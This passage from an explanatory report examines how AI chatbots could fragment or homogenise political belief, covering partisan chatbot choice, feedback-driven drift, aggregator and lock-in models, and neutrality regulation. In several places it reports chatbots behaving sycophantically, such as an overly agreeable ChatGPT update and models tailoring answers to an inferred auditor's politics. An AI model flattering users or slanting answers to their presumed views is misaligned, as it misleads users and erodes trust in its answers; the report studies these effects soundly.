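Belief could also fragment if most Republicans used one chatbot, most Democrats used another, and the two gave different answers. Each camp would then hear one set of answers, different from the other camp's. This is the "one answer per camp" case in the six-person example, where each camp became more uniform. It could happen even if neither chatbot flattered its users or knew anything about them. It also isn't a filter bubble, because people choose the chatbot themselves.

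The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has warned that people might seek out AIs that reinforce what they already believe. The political scientist Andrew Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that separate models for different political views would lower the stakes, because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But he asked whether it is good for people to use an AI that "only tells you things you already believe."

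*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small political difference between chatbots could grow. People choose a chatbot whose politics suit them. Each company then trains its model on feedback from its own users, which moves the model toward their views. As the differences become more noticeable, more people choose by politics. The researchers call this loop the *centrifugal alignment spiral*. It could happen even if no company intends to make a partisan product.

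### Do people choose chatbots by party?

In a companion experiment that Törnberg and colleagues summarize, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the paid one, so people still chose along party lines when they were paid for accuracy.

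Participants also tended to stick with their choice. Overall, 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among the four. The researchers' estimates imply a rate of about 77% when people saw the models' names and 65% when they saw neutral labels. Brand loyalty may therefore explain some of the repeat choices, although people may also have returned to a model because they thought it was better.

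Signs of the same sorting also appear outside experiments. *@Grok Is This True?* analyzes about 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity.

A chatbot's reputation can attract supporters of one party even when its answers wouldn't. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who rated the major models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing on contentious political questions. Republicans who chose Grok that year for its conservative image may have got answers they would have considered liberal. The essay also reports that people in both parties didn't seem to want a sycophantic AI that kept them in an echo chamber.

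Most people who ask chatbots about politics still use ChatGPT. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, by the marketing-data company Evertune, estimates that 70–85% of people who asked chatbots about Republicans, Democrats or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Evertune has an interest in selling such data, but its estimate fits Pew's finding that far more adults use ChatGPT than Grok or Claude. As long as large numbers of both Republicans and Democrats use ChatGPT, OpenAI gets feedback from both.

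### Does partisan feedback change a model?

To test this, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each of three small, openly available models on feedback from simulated users. For one copy, 90% of these users were Democrats and 10% Republicans, and for the other the proportions were reversed. Each simulated user compared several answers to a Pew survey question and preferred the one most popular with real members of their party.

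The researchers next asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, without mentioning the user's politics. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five training runs for each model, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. If the feedback had no political effect, all five runs for a given model would come out that way only one time in 32.

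Two copies can disagree often without being far apart politically. In a later test with an even smaller Qwen model, the copies gave different answers to 31.9% of questions. The researchers scored each answer by subtracting its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats, so an answer chosen by 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans scores 20 points. The copies' scores differed by only 5.7 points on average. Many of the differences must have been politically neutral or in the opposite direction from the one expected, and some were probably due to chance in training.

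The effect sometimes spread to subjects that the feedback hadn't covered. When the researchers left a whole area, such as foreign policy, out of the training questions, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on about a third or more of the questions in that area. Mistral's political shift was stable mainly on economics and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's changes varied.

These experiments show that partisan feedback can separate models, but not how much it separates commercial ones. The researchers deliberately used an extreme split and strong training. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1% of questions, and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%. Real users also vary much more than the simulated ones, who always preferred their party's most popular answer, and companies can filter the user feedback they train on.

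User feedback has changed a commercial chatbot before. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes how OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable and promised to rely less on short-term feedback. The chatbot had become more agreeable in general rather than shifting toward one party, but the case suggests that feedback can change a product in ways its developer didn't want, and that the developer can respond quickly if it notices.

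### When would the gap keep growing?

Nobody has observed the whole loop, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated it. They placed 5,000 users and four chatbots on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with the users in two camps centered on −0.4 and 0.4. In each round, users tended to choose a chatbot close to their own views. Each chatbot then moved toward its audience, while a weaker force pulled it back toward the center:

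new position = position + 0.05 × (audience average − position) − 0.01 × position

A simplified version with two chatbots, at −0.05 and 0.05, shows why the gap can grow or shrink. Suppose everyone is exactly at the center of their camp, at −0.4 or 0.4, and 60% of each camp choose the chatbot on their own side. The right-hand chatbot's audience then averages 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. This is further right than the chatbot, so the chatbot moves right to about 0.051, and slightly more people will choose by politics in the next round. If only 55% choose the chatbot on their own side, its audience averages 0.04, and the chatbot moves left to 0.049.

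In this simplified version, the gap grows only if people's sensitivity to small political differences is above 3 on the researchers' scale. The companion experiment implies a value of about 1, 2 or 4, depending on the task and on how different the chatbots seemed to participants, which the experiment didn't measure. The main simulation used 4, but Törnberg and colleagues report that the gap may or may not grow at plausible values. It is more likely to grow if people tend to return to the same chatbot, and less likely if the pull toward the center is stronger.

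The researchers haven't tested whether people would notice the differences between the trained copies or choose one because of them. They suggest an experiment in which participants choose a copy without knowing which is which.

Even if the loop did run, it wouldn't necessarily drive people apart. With a sensitivity of 4, the two chatbots in the simplified version end up at about −0.26 and 0.26, and each gets about 89% of its users from one camp. Despite this heavy sorting, each chatbot is still more moderate than its camp, which averages 0.4 from the center. By the same arithmetic as in the six-person example, listening to these chatbots would make each camp more uniform and bring the camps somewhat closer together, though less than a single answer in the middle would.

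This is reassuring only if the people who give feedback are typical users. If the most partisan users rate far more answers than others do, a chatbot could become more extreme than its average user and push its other users toward more extreme views.

### Would pooling feedback help?

If models grow apart because they learn from different audiences, one remedy is to train them on feedback from everybody. Törnberg and colleagues tested this with the smallest Qwen model, replacing more and more of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The middle column here is approximate and assumes an evenly divided population:

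| Share of feedback from the whole population | Resulting party mix for each copy | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90/10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50/50 | 3.8% |

The same numbers give a rough idea of what milder sorting would do. In a market with two chatbots, if the parties' choices differed by 19.9 points, each chatbot's audience would be split about 60/40 by party. The copies with that mix disagreed on 10.0% of questions, compared with 3.8% when both learned from the same population. The 3.8% probably reflects chance. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures could easily change.

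A company with users from both parties can pool their feedback fairly easily. Rival companies have less reason to pool theirs, since feedback is valuable and customers may like the differences between chatbots. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets or independent audits, which wouldn't require companies to exchange users' raw data. But somebody would have to decide whose preferences the shared data should represent and how much to protect minority views. Pooling would also make chatbots more alike, which is partly how it would reduce fragmentation.

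A company could instead keep users from both camps by adapting its answers to each user. ChatGPT does this slightly, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy. Törnberg and colleagues' exploratory test suggests that models may differ in how they adapt. Mistral had separated least under partisan feedback, but telling it the user's party changed its answers to 19–24% of questions. The same information changed only 3–4% of answers from Qwen, which had separated most.

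### How far apart are real systems?

The leading chatbots still have fairly similar politics, with Grok as the main exception. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six of them before Sweden's election in September 2026. They asked each model in Swedish to write speeches, essays, letters and other texts about 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro. An AI model scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to 2 (entirely for it).

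When the request didn't specify a side, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. ChatGPT's model differed mostly because it wrote balanced texts more often. Grok ranked the proposals differently from the others, with an average correlation of 0.63 with the other five, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest. Its largest differences were on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
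|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |

These are among the widest gaps in the study, and on the last two proposals all the models leaned the same way on average. All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, although Grok was almost exactly as close to the center-right Moderates. None of the differences in distance to the parties was statistically significant. Bruinsma and colleagues hadn't finished checking the AI's scores against human judgments, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

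Users could also get any of the models to argue for a particular side. On average, the models complied with 83–93% of requests for a text in favor of a proposal, and with at least 97% of requests for a text against one. Someone who wants help with a speech against immigration therefore doesn't need a right-wing chatbot. The choice of system matters more for people who ask an open question and accept the answer.

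Feedback from conservative users probably isn't the main reason for Grok's political position. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots, including two overtly political ones, and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, and Timoneda found a marked difference between two versions of it. A developer can change a model's politics directly, without relying on user feedback.

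xAI has also extended the rivalry to reference works. In late 2025 it released Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by Grok. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, explain that one aim was to provide an unbiased alternative to Wikipedia, which critics accuse of favoring liberals. Conservatives and liberals could therefore end up using different encyclopedias as well as different chatbots.

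Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that standard political questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the kind of person it infers is asking. If some models adapt more than others, an audit may exaggerate or hide the differences between models that ordinary users would see.

Rival companies' models can also make the same questionable recommendation if they rely on the same sources. Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies all recommended Japan's Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though those voters had other parties to choose from. They traced this to the web pages the models could access, since major Japanese news outlets blocked AI systems while the Communist Party's material was unusually open.

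### National models and neutrality rules

Governments can create sharper differences between AI systems than customers do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions substantially more often than models from elsewhere. People in two countries could therefore disagree about an event because only one group's chatbot will discuss it.

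But a model's country of origin only partly predicts its political leanings. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research by De Bie and colleagues that found clear differences between models from the same country. Google's Gemini favored progressive values, while Grok tended toward conservative nationalism, and Chinese models also differed from one another. Answers also varied with the language of the question, so two people using the same model in different languages may get different political perspectives.

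The US government has presented its intervention as a defense of accuracy. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy on July 1 under which companies may be violating the legal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives." The FTC said this could apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups.

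If regulators applied such a rule evenly, it might keep rival chatbots' answers from diverging, but someone would have to decide which answers are neutral. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the government may not decide what is true. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers.

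Critics also doubt that the government would treat all companies alike. An opinion piece in The New Republic points out that the FTC's proposal mentions xAI only in a footnote about how companies advertise accuracy, while its only example of a company that might slant its answers is Anthropic. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) makes a similar complaint about a December 1 speech in which Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics on users. If officials pressed only companies they considered liberal, all the major chatbots could move toward the governing party's views, and might move again after the next election. If those companies resisted, the dispute could lead people to associate each chatbot with a party.

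### Do people accept corrections from the other side's chatbot?

Rival systems would do less damage if people still believed the other side's chatbot when it corrected them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Both experiments used a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The researchers gave each version a political outlook and restricted it mostly to news outlets on its side, but told both to consult independent fact-checkers where possible.

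In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four of the headlines with one version of the chatbot and four with the other, and rated them again. Trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points on average when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.78 points when a chatbot correctly called it false.

Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made little difference. A chatbot that did was slightly better at raising trust in true headlines, but no better at lowering trust in false ones. The main exception was a true headline that favored the other side. In that case, participants found a chatbot they saw as politically distant less convincing than one they saw as closer to the middle.

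People also believed the chatbots' incorrect verdicts. Trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when the chatbot called it false, about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. University of Washington researchers similarly found that both Democrats and Republicans who used a biased version of ChatGPT moved toward its bias. People who use an opposing chatbot therefore seem open to its errors as well as its corrections.

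Explicitly labeling a chatbot as partisan may make people less receptive to it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants were told beforehand that it was biased against their party. In the study by He and colleagues, participants had only seen examples of the outlets each chatbot used. Politicians' accusations of bias could therefore do more than the bias itself to stop people from accepting corrections.

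In the second experiment, He and colleagues let 293 people choose a chatbot. 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning version, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most people on each side therefore turned down a chatbot that could probably have corrected them about as well as the one they chose.

The choice also affected how accurate their information was. Across the two experiments, the left-leaning chatbot correctly identified 88–91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80–86%, probably in part because they searched different outlets. Both judged most headlines correctly and had access to the same fact-checkers. Rival commercial systems that shared no sources could disagree much more often. These experiments don't show whom people would believe if two chatbots gave opposite verdicts.

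## What happens when AI learns from opinions it has shaped?

An AI model can influence the data that later models learn from. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what tariffs do to prices, believes the answer and repeats it in a blog post. A company then collects that post, along with thousands like it, to train its next model. The posts look as if thousands of people reached the same conclusion separately, although they all got it from ChatGPT. The next model becomes more likely to give the same answer, and more people repeat it.

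An AI that learns from opinions it has shaped could make beliefs more uniform over the years, even if each conversation has little effect. Rival models with separate audiences could each have their own feedback loop, but most of the research is about a single AI that everyone shares.

### How answers get back into training

AI can learn from opinions it has shaped most directly by training on its conversations with users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six chatbot developers and found that all six train on users' chats. Anthropic announced only in August 2025 that it would start doing so unless users opted out.

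The other route is the public web. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the sites that other important sites link to most, and highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected sites, such as small business and local club sites.

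These figures don't measure how many *opinions* on the web came from AI. A person who asks a chatbot to fix their grammar may still be expressing their own view. Someone else may restate ChatGPT's answer in their own words, and no detector could find that.

### How people reach a consensus by averaging

One theory of the loop builds on a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In *DeGroot learning*, each person starts with an estimate of something, such as how much a tariff will raise prices. In every round, they replace it with a weighted average of estimates from the people they listen to, usually including themselves. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through a chain of acquaintances, they normally all end up with the same estimate.

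That consensus may be less accurate than people's original evidence allowed. If everyone's evidence was equally good, the best estimate is the simple average of their initial estimates. But DeGroot learning gives more influence to people with more listeners, because their estimates enter more averages in every round.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to this model. Their AI is an *aggregator*, a source that averages people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Two equations describe what happens in each round:

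*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ* *a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) *m*(*t*)

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *βᵢ*) Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*) + *βᵢ* *a*(*t*)

The first equation updates the AI, and the second updates each person. The symbols mean the following:

- *t* is the number of the round.
- *a*(*t*) is the AI's answer in that round.
- *pᵢ*(*t*) is the belief of person *i*, and *pⱼ*(*t*) is the belief of person *j*.
- *m*(*t*) = Σᵢ *αᵢ* *pᵢ*(*t*) is the average belief in the AI's training data. The *training weight* *αᵢ* is person *i*'s share of that data, and the weights add up to 1.
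- *ρ* is the AI's *persistence*, between 0 and 1. A high value means that the AI mostly keeps its old answer, so it updates slowly.
- *Tᵢⱼ* is how much person *i* listens to person *j*. For each person, these weights add up to 1.
- *βᵢ* is person *i*'s *reliance* on the AI, also between 0 and 1.

The *learning gap* is the distance between the final consensus and the simple average of everyone's original beliefs. The AI improves learning if it makes this gap smaller than it would be without AI.

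### An example with three people

Three people start with estimates of 9, 3 and 3 and listen to one another equally. Without AI, they agree on the average, 5, after one round, and the learning gap is zero.

We now add an AI that trains only on the first person, perhaps because only that person posts online. Everyone's reliance is 0.3, and the AI's persistence is 0.7. In Acemoglu and colleagues' set-up, the AI's first answer comes from people's original beliefs, so it is 9.

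| Round | Each person's belief | The AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9, 3 and 3 | None yet |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 6.68 | 7.32 |
| Eventually | 7 | 7 |

In round 2, for example, each person's belief is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2. Everyone settles on 7, so the learning gap is 2. They would have settled on 4 if the AI had trained only on the second person, and stayed at 5 if it had trained on all three equally. The training weights therefore shift the consensus toward the people whose views are in the data, even though nobody in the example lies or is stubborn.

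Faster updating would help these three people. With a persistence of 0.1, they would settle on 6, because the AI would more quickly replace its biased first answer with the group's view. The example therefore doesn't show the paper's main result, that fast updating is dangerous. That danger appears when the group's own view is already distorted.

### Why fast updating is risky

Acemoglu and colleagues show this with a majority group and a minority group whose members mostly talk within their own group. Suppose the majority is two-thirds of the population, and two people from the same group are ten times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups. Members of the majority then have more listeners because their group is larger. By the paper's formulas, the majority's original evidence determines 78% of the consensus without AI, rather than the ideal 67%.

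Training an AI on both groups in proportion to their size may not fix this. The table applies the formulas to invented cases. Each figure is the majority's share of influence over the consensus, so the closer it is to 67%, the better.

| | Both groups have a reliance of 0.3 | Majority has a reliance of 0.1, minority 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 78% |
| Fast AI (persistence 0.1), majority has 67% of training weight | 71% | 83% |
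| Fast AI (persistence 0.1), majority has 40% of training weight | 53% | 69% |
| Slow AI (persistence 0.95), majority has 67% of training weight | 67% | 71% |

With proportional training, the fast AI helps if both groups rely on it equally, but does harm if the minority relies on it much more. In that case, the minority listens mostly to an AI that largely repeats the majority's views, so its members pass on less of what their own group knew. Reducing the majority's training weight to 40% fixes this but overcorrects when reliance is equal. The slow AI helps in both cases.

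A 50% weight would improve on having no AI in both of these cases. But developers don't know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any training weights help throughout a range of possibilities. They prove that some range of weights does if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none do if it updates faster (mathematically, the set of weights that work has measure zero).

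Deliberately favoring the minority isn't a reliable solution either. When both groups rely on the AI equally and modestly, favoring the minority improves learning at intermediate levels of segregation but can worsen it when the groups are well mixed or very separate.

The extreme case of an AI that almost never updates shows why slowness helps. It keeps repeating an average of what people believed before they influenced one another, and eventually everyone adopts that average. If the training weights match the groups' sizes, the result is the ideal consensus however people are connected. But this works so well only because nothing new happens in the model. A real chatbot that never updated would soon be wrong about tariffs. Nobody has measured where real chatbots fall relative to the threshold, and those that search the web can pick up new opinions without retraining.

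### Local aggregators and a global one

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one AI for everybody with several specialized ones. Suppose people in a fishing port know about fish stocks and people in a farming valley know about soil. Each place has a *local aggregator*, such as a newspaper, a professional body or a specialized AI. It trains only on local people's beliefs about the subject they know, and they rely on it more than outsiders do. A *global aggregator* instead applies the same training weights to both subjects.

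They prove that local aggregators improve learning on both subjects compared with having none. Replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one subject. The global aggregator has to give the port a lot of weight to do well on fish, but has to give that weight to the valley to do well on soil.

This is a good argument for preserving specialized sources but a weaker one against general chatbots. In the model, the global aggregator can't vary its weights by subject. A language model can learn from its training data that fishermen know more about fish, and chatbots already do something like this if Williams is right that they mostly repeat expert opinion. The set-up also favors the local aggregators by training each one only on data from people with first-hand knowledge. In practice, somebody would have to decide who those people are, which is much harder for immigration than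 for fish.

### Could false beliefs become locked in?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that new evidence may never correct a false consensus. They define *lock-in* as a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

In one mathematical model, each person makes a new, imperfect measurement of some quantity in every round. Everyone tells the AI what they believe and how confident they are, and the AI combines these reports and sends back the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, but it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and makes the same mistake.

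Whether this gets out of control depends on *N*, the number of people plus the AI, and on two levels of trust. *λ*₁ is how much the AI trusts each person's report, and *λ*₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means taking the reported confidence at face value, and a value of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. False beliefs lock in if

(*N* − 1) *λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

The left-hand side is how much confidence comes back for each unit that goes around the loop. At 1.1, recycled confidence grows by 10% with each pass. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the recycled confidence eventually outweighs it and preserves people's early errors. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, beliefs converged on the truth in 15 runs at 0.9 but on a false value in every run at 1.1.

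With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both levels of trust are even slightly above 0.1. This low threshold depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it averaged them instead, giving each person a hundredth of the weight, the left-hand side would equal *λ*₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than its own stated confidence justified. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million strangers can be less persuasive than a talk with five friends.

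They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority that read and summarized everyone's opinions. The simulated people then revised their views. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic, including Ginsburg, where opinion had started balanced around 0.5.

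Simple averaging couldn't produce that result, because a group that averages its views equally stays at its original average. Something else must have pushed the groups outward, possibly the language model itself. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that simulated people of this kind drift toward an opinion built into the model and keep little of their starting opinion. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the variance in simulated people's opinions fell by 44% when they heard from no one else, compared with 70–86% in groups. So about half or more of the convergence in those groups might have happened without any discussion.

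Including people may preserve more variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants repeatedly revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included humans balanced creativity and diversity better.

### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models on a free website over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted diversity as high when two randomly chosen concepts were usually far apart on the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

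If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. For these concepts, it fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues can't fully explain the difference.

They also expected diversity to fall faster after the website switched to a newer version of a model, trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for user identity and other factors. All six measures pointed toward lower diversity after new versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant.

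Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. What people type into a chatbot is only indirect evidence of what they believe. Users may have brought a narrower range of tasks to a new version because it was better at some of them. Even if a new version narrowed people's thinking, that would confirm only half of the loop, because the new version could give narrower answers without having learned them from earlier users.

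### What if people stop finding things out for themselves?

If people stop gathering evidence, there is less new evidence to correct the feedback loop. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how people could stop gathering it even when AI gives excellent advice.

Without AI, a shop owner who wants to know how a tariff will affect her prices reads the trade press, questions suppliers and perhaps posts what she learns on a forum. She does this for her own benefit, but other people learn about tariffs too. If an AI tells her what to charge, she may skip the research, and then others learn nothing from her. It is sensible for each person to do less research, but when many people do, they reduce the knowledge that everyone depends on, including the AI.

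The model measures shared knowledge by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's uncertainty. From one period to the next,

new precision = 1 / [drift + 1 / (old precision + what people discover)]

*Drift* is the uncertainty that builds up because the world changes. If precision starts at 1, people's discoveries add 1 and drift is 0.5, precision ends at 1 again, so knowledge is stable. If AI advice halves what people discover and nothing else changes, precision gradually falls to 0.78. In the model, though, someone who understands less about tariffs in general also gets less out of studying how they affect her own shop, so people make even less effort and knowledge falls further.

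This can end in *knowledge collapse*, in which shared knowledge disappears entirely. Collapse happens from any starting point if the AI's personal advice is accurate enough and people's effort to learn falls by more than 4% for every 1% drop in the benefit of extra learning. If effort is less sensitive than that, better AI still reduces shared knowledge but doesn't cause a sudden collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues find that people are best off with AI advice of limited accuracy, and they consider having regulators add noise to it. Better ways of pooling what people discover, however, always help.

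They don't estimate how sensitive real people are, and 4% seems like a lot, but they cite evidence for the first step. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out people whose main job is to produce and pass on knowledge. She compares them to grandmothers, whose decades of experience, according to evolutionary anthropology, help younger relatives survive. Senior doctors, teachers and engineers don't produce and pass on knowledge only to solve their own problems, so they would still have a reason to do it if AI gave advice.

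Robbins is right that this would prevent a total collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the level of knowledge can't fall to zero if some new knowledge arrives regardless of ordinary people's effort. But it could still become very low. In their version, the new knowledge comes from AI-generated data, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics. For political questions, the people Robbins has in mind would include reporters and researchers, and someone has to keep paying them when readers get their answers from a chatbot.

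### How realistic are the assumptions?

The aggregator model assumes that no new evidence arrives after the start, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose the three people from the earlier example also give 10% of the weight in each round to new, unbiased evidence that the answer is 5. They now end up at 5 instead of 7, even though the AI still trains only on the first person. The correction is slow, with the remaining error halving about every 14 rounds.

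Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general result of this kind. One of his examples is a website that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes videos with high predictions, which makes the predictions partly come true. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes without the website's influence, but the website first predicts 2. If actual viewing time is a weighted average, with 10% weight on those 10 minutes and 90% on the last prediction, people watch for 2.8 minutes, and this becomes the next prediction. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 90% of the original error is gone after 22 rounds. Hardt shows that even when a model's influence is much stronger, developers can keep the loop stable by shrinking its predictions each time they retrain it, although stronger influence requires more shrinking.

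Hardt's model and the lock-in model from Qiu and colleagues both allow for new evidence, but they reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about confidence. In Hardt's model, the website's influence either is limited or can be damped. In the lock-in model, people and the AI become surer each time they hear their own views repeated, and nothing limits how sure they become. Hardt's result also requires the training data to include some outcome that the AI doesn't control. Price statistics can provide one in a debate about whether tariffs raise prices, but there is no equivalent in a debate about whether tariffs are fair. Shared AI could therefore probably shift moral views more permanently than factual ones.

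Both the aggregator model and the lock-in model also assume that people never learn to discount the AI. In the three-person example, reducing everyone's reliance from 0.3 to 0.1 would move the consensus from 7 to 6, and in the lock-in model less trust can bring the loop below the threshold. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did seem to allow for flattery, which is some reason for optimism, but flattery is fairly easy to spot. To discount the loop correctly, a user would have to know how much of an answer came from people who had listened to an earlier chatbot. Asking a second chatbot may not help, because the two may tend to make the same mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues list more sophisticated users as a subject for future research.

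Finally, the models assume that developers don't filter what the AI learns from. But developers can remove duplicates and low-quality pages, try to exclude AI-written text, and keep older human writing in the training data. Hardt cites research showing that fresh or accumulated human data can stabilize the training of language models. The most central websites also contain the least AI text, so a developer who favors them will train on less of it.

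But filters can also remove the wrong text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) compared human and AI-written social media comments and found that current standards of data quality are poorly suited to human conversation. AI comments tend to be more structured and more like reference material. A filter that selects well-organized, informative text could therefore discard comments from people arguing in their own words and keep a chatbot's summary of the argument.

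Filtering the web also doesn't address the later training on human ratings. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), studies most consistently trace the narrow range of models' answers to the later stages of training. Qiu and colleagues point out that training on ratings treats human preferences as if AI had not influenced them. A rater who has used chatbots for years may prefer an answer partly because it sounds like a chatbot's.

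Personalization could slow the loss of variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who wrote with AI help. Repeatedly updating a shared model on their writing reduced the diversity of their language faster and further than leaving the model unchanged. When the AI instead learned mainly from each author's own writing, the final level of diversity was three times as high (0.171 instead of 0.057). The simulation covers writing style rather than beliefs. If beliefs behave similarly, personalization would protect some of the variety that a shared model removes, even though it also raises fears of filter bubbles. Qiu and colleagues warn, however, that a personal AI can lock in one person's errors, as a shared AI can for everyone.

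## What kind of disagreement helps a society find its mistakes?

If shared models or feedback loops leave most people with the same false belief, society can correct it only if someone notices the mistake and others listen. John Stuart Mill, who feared that modern life was making everyone alike, gave the best-known argument for protecting people who notice such mistakes.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that we can never be sure an opinion we want to suppress is false. People who silence it because they feel certain are treating their certainty as absolute, so he concluded that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." Mill thought almost everyone admits to being fallible in general, but few people allow for it when they judge a particular question.

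One objection is that people have to act on their beliefs, even though any of them might be wrong. Mill agreed, but he thought we are entitled to act confidently on a belief only if others have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it.

Part of Mill's argument still applies to a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, even though the chatbot doesn't silence anyone. If a million people believe something about tariffs because ChatGPT told them, and few ever hear a good objection, the lack of objections isn't evidence that the belief has survived criticism. But Mill's argument doesn't show how much disagreement a society needs, or whether all disagreement is equally useful.

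### Why a thousand people can count as ten

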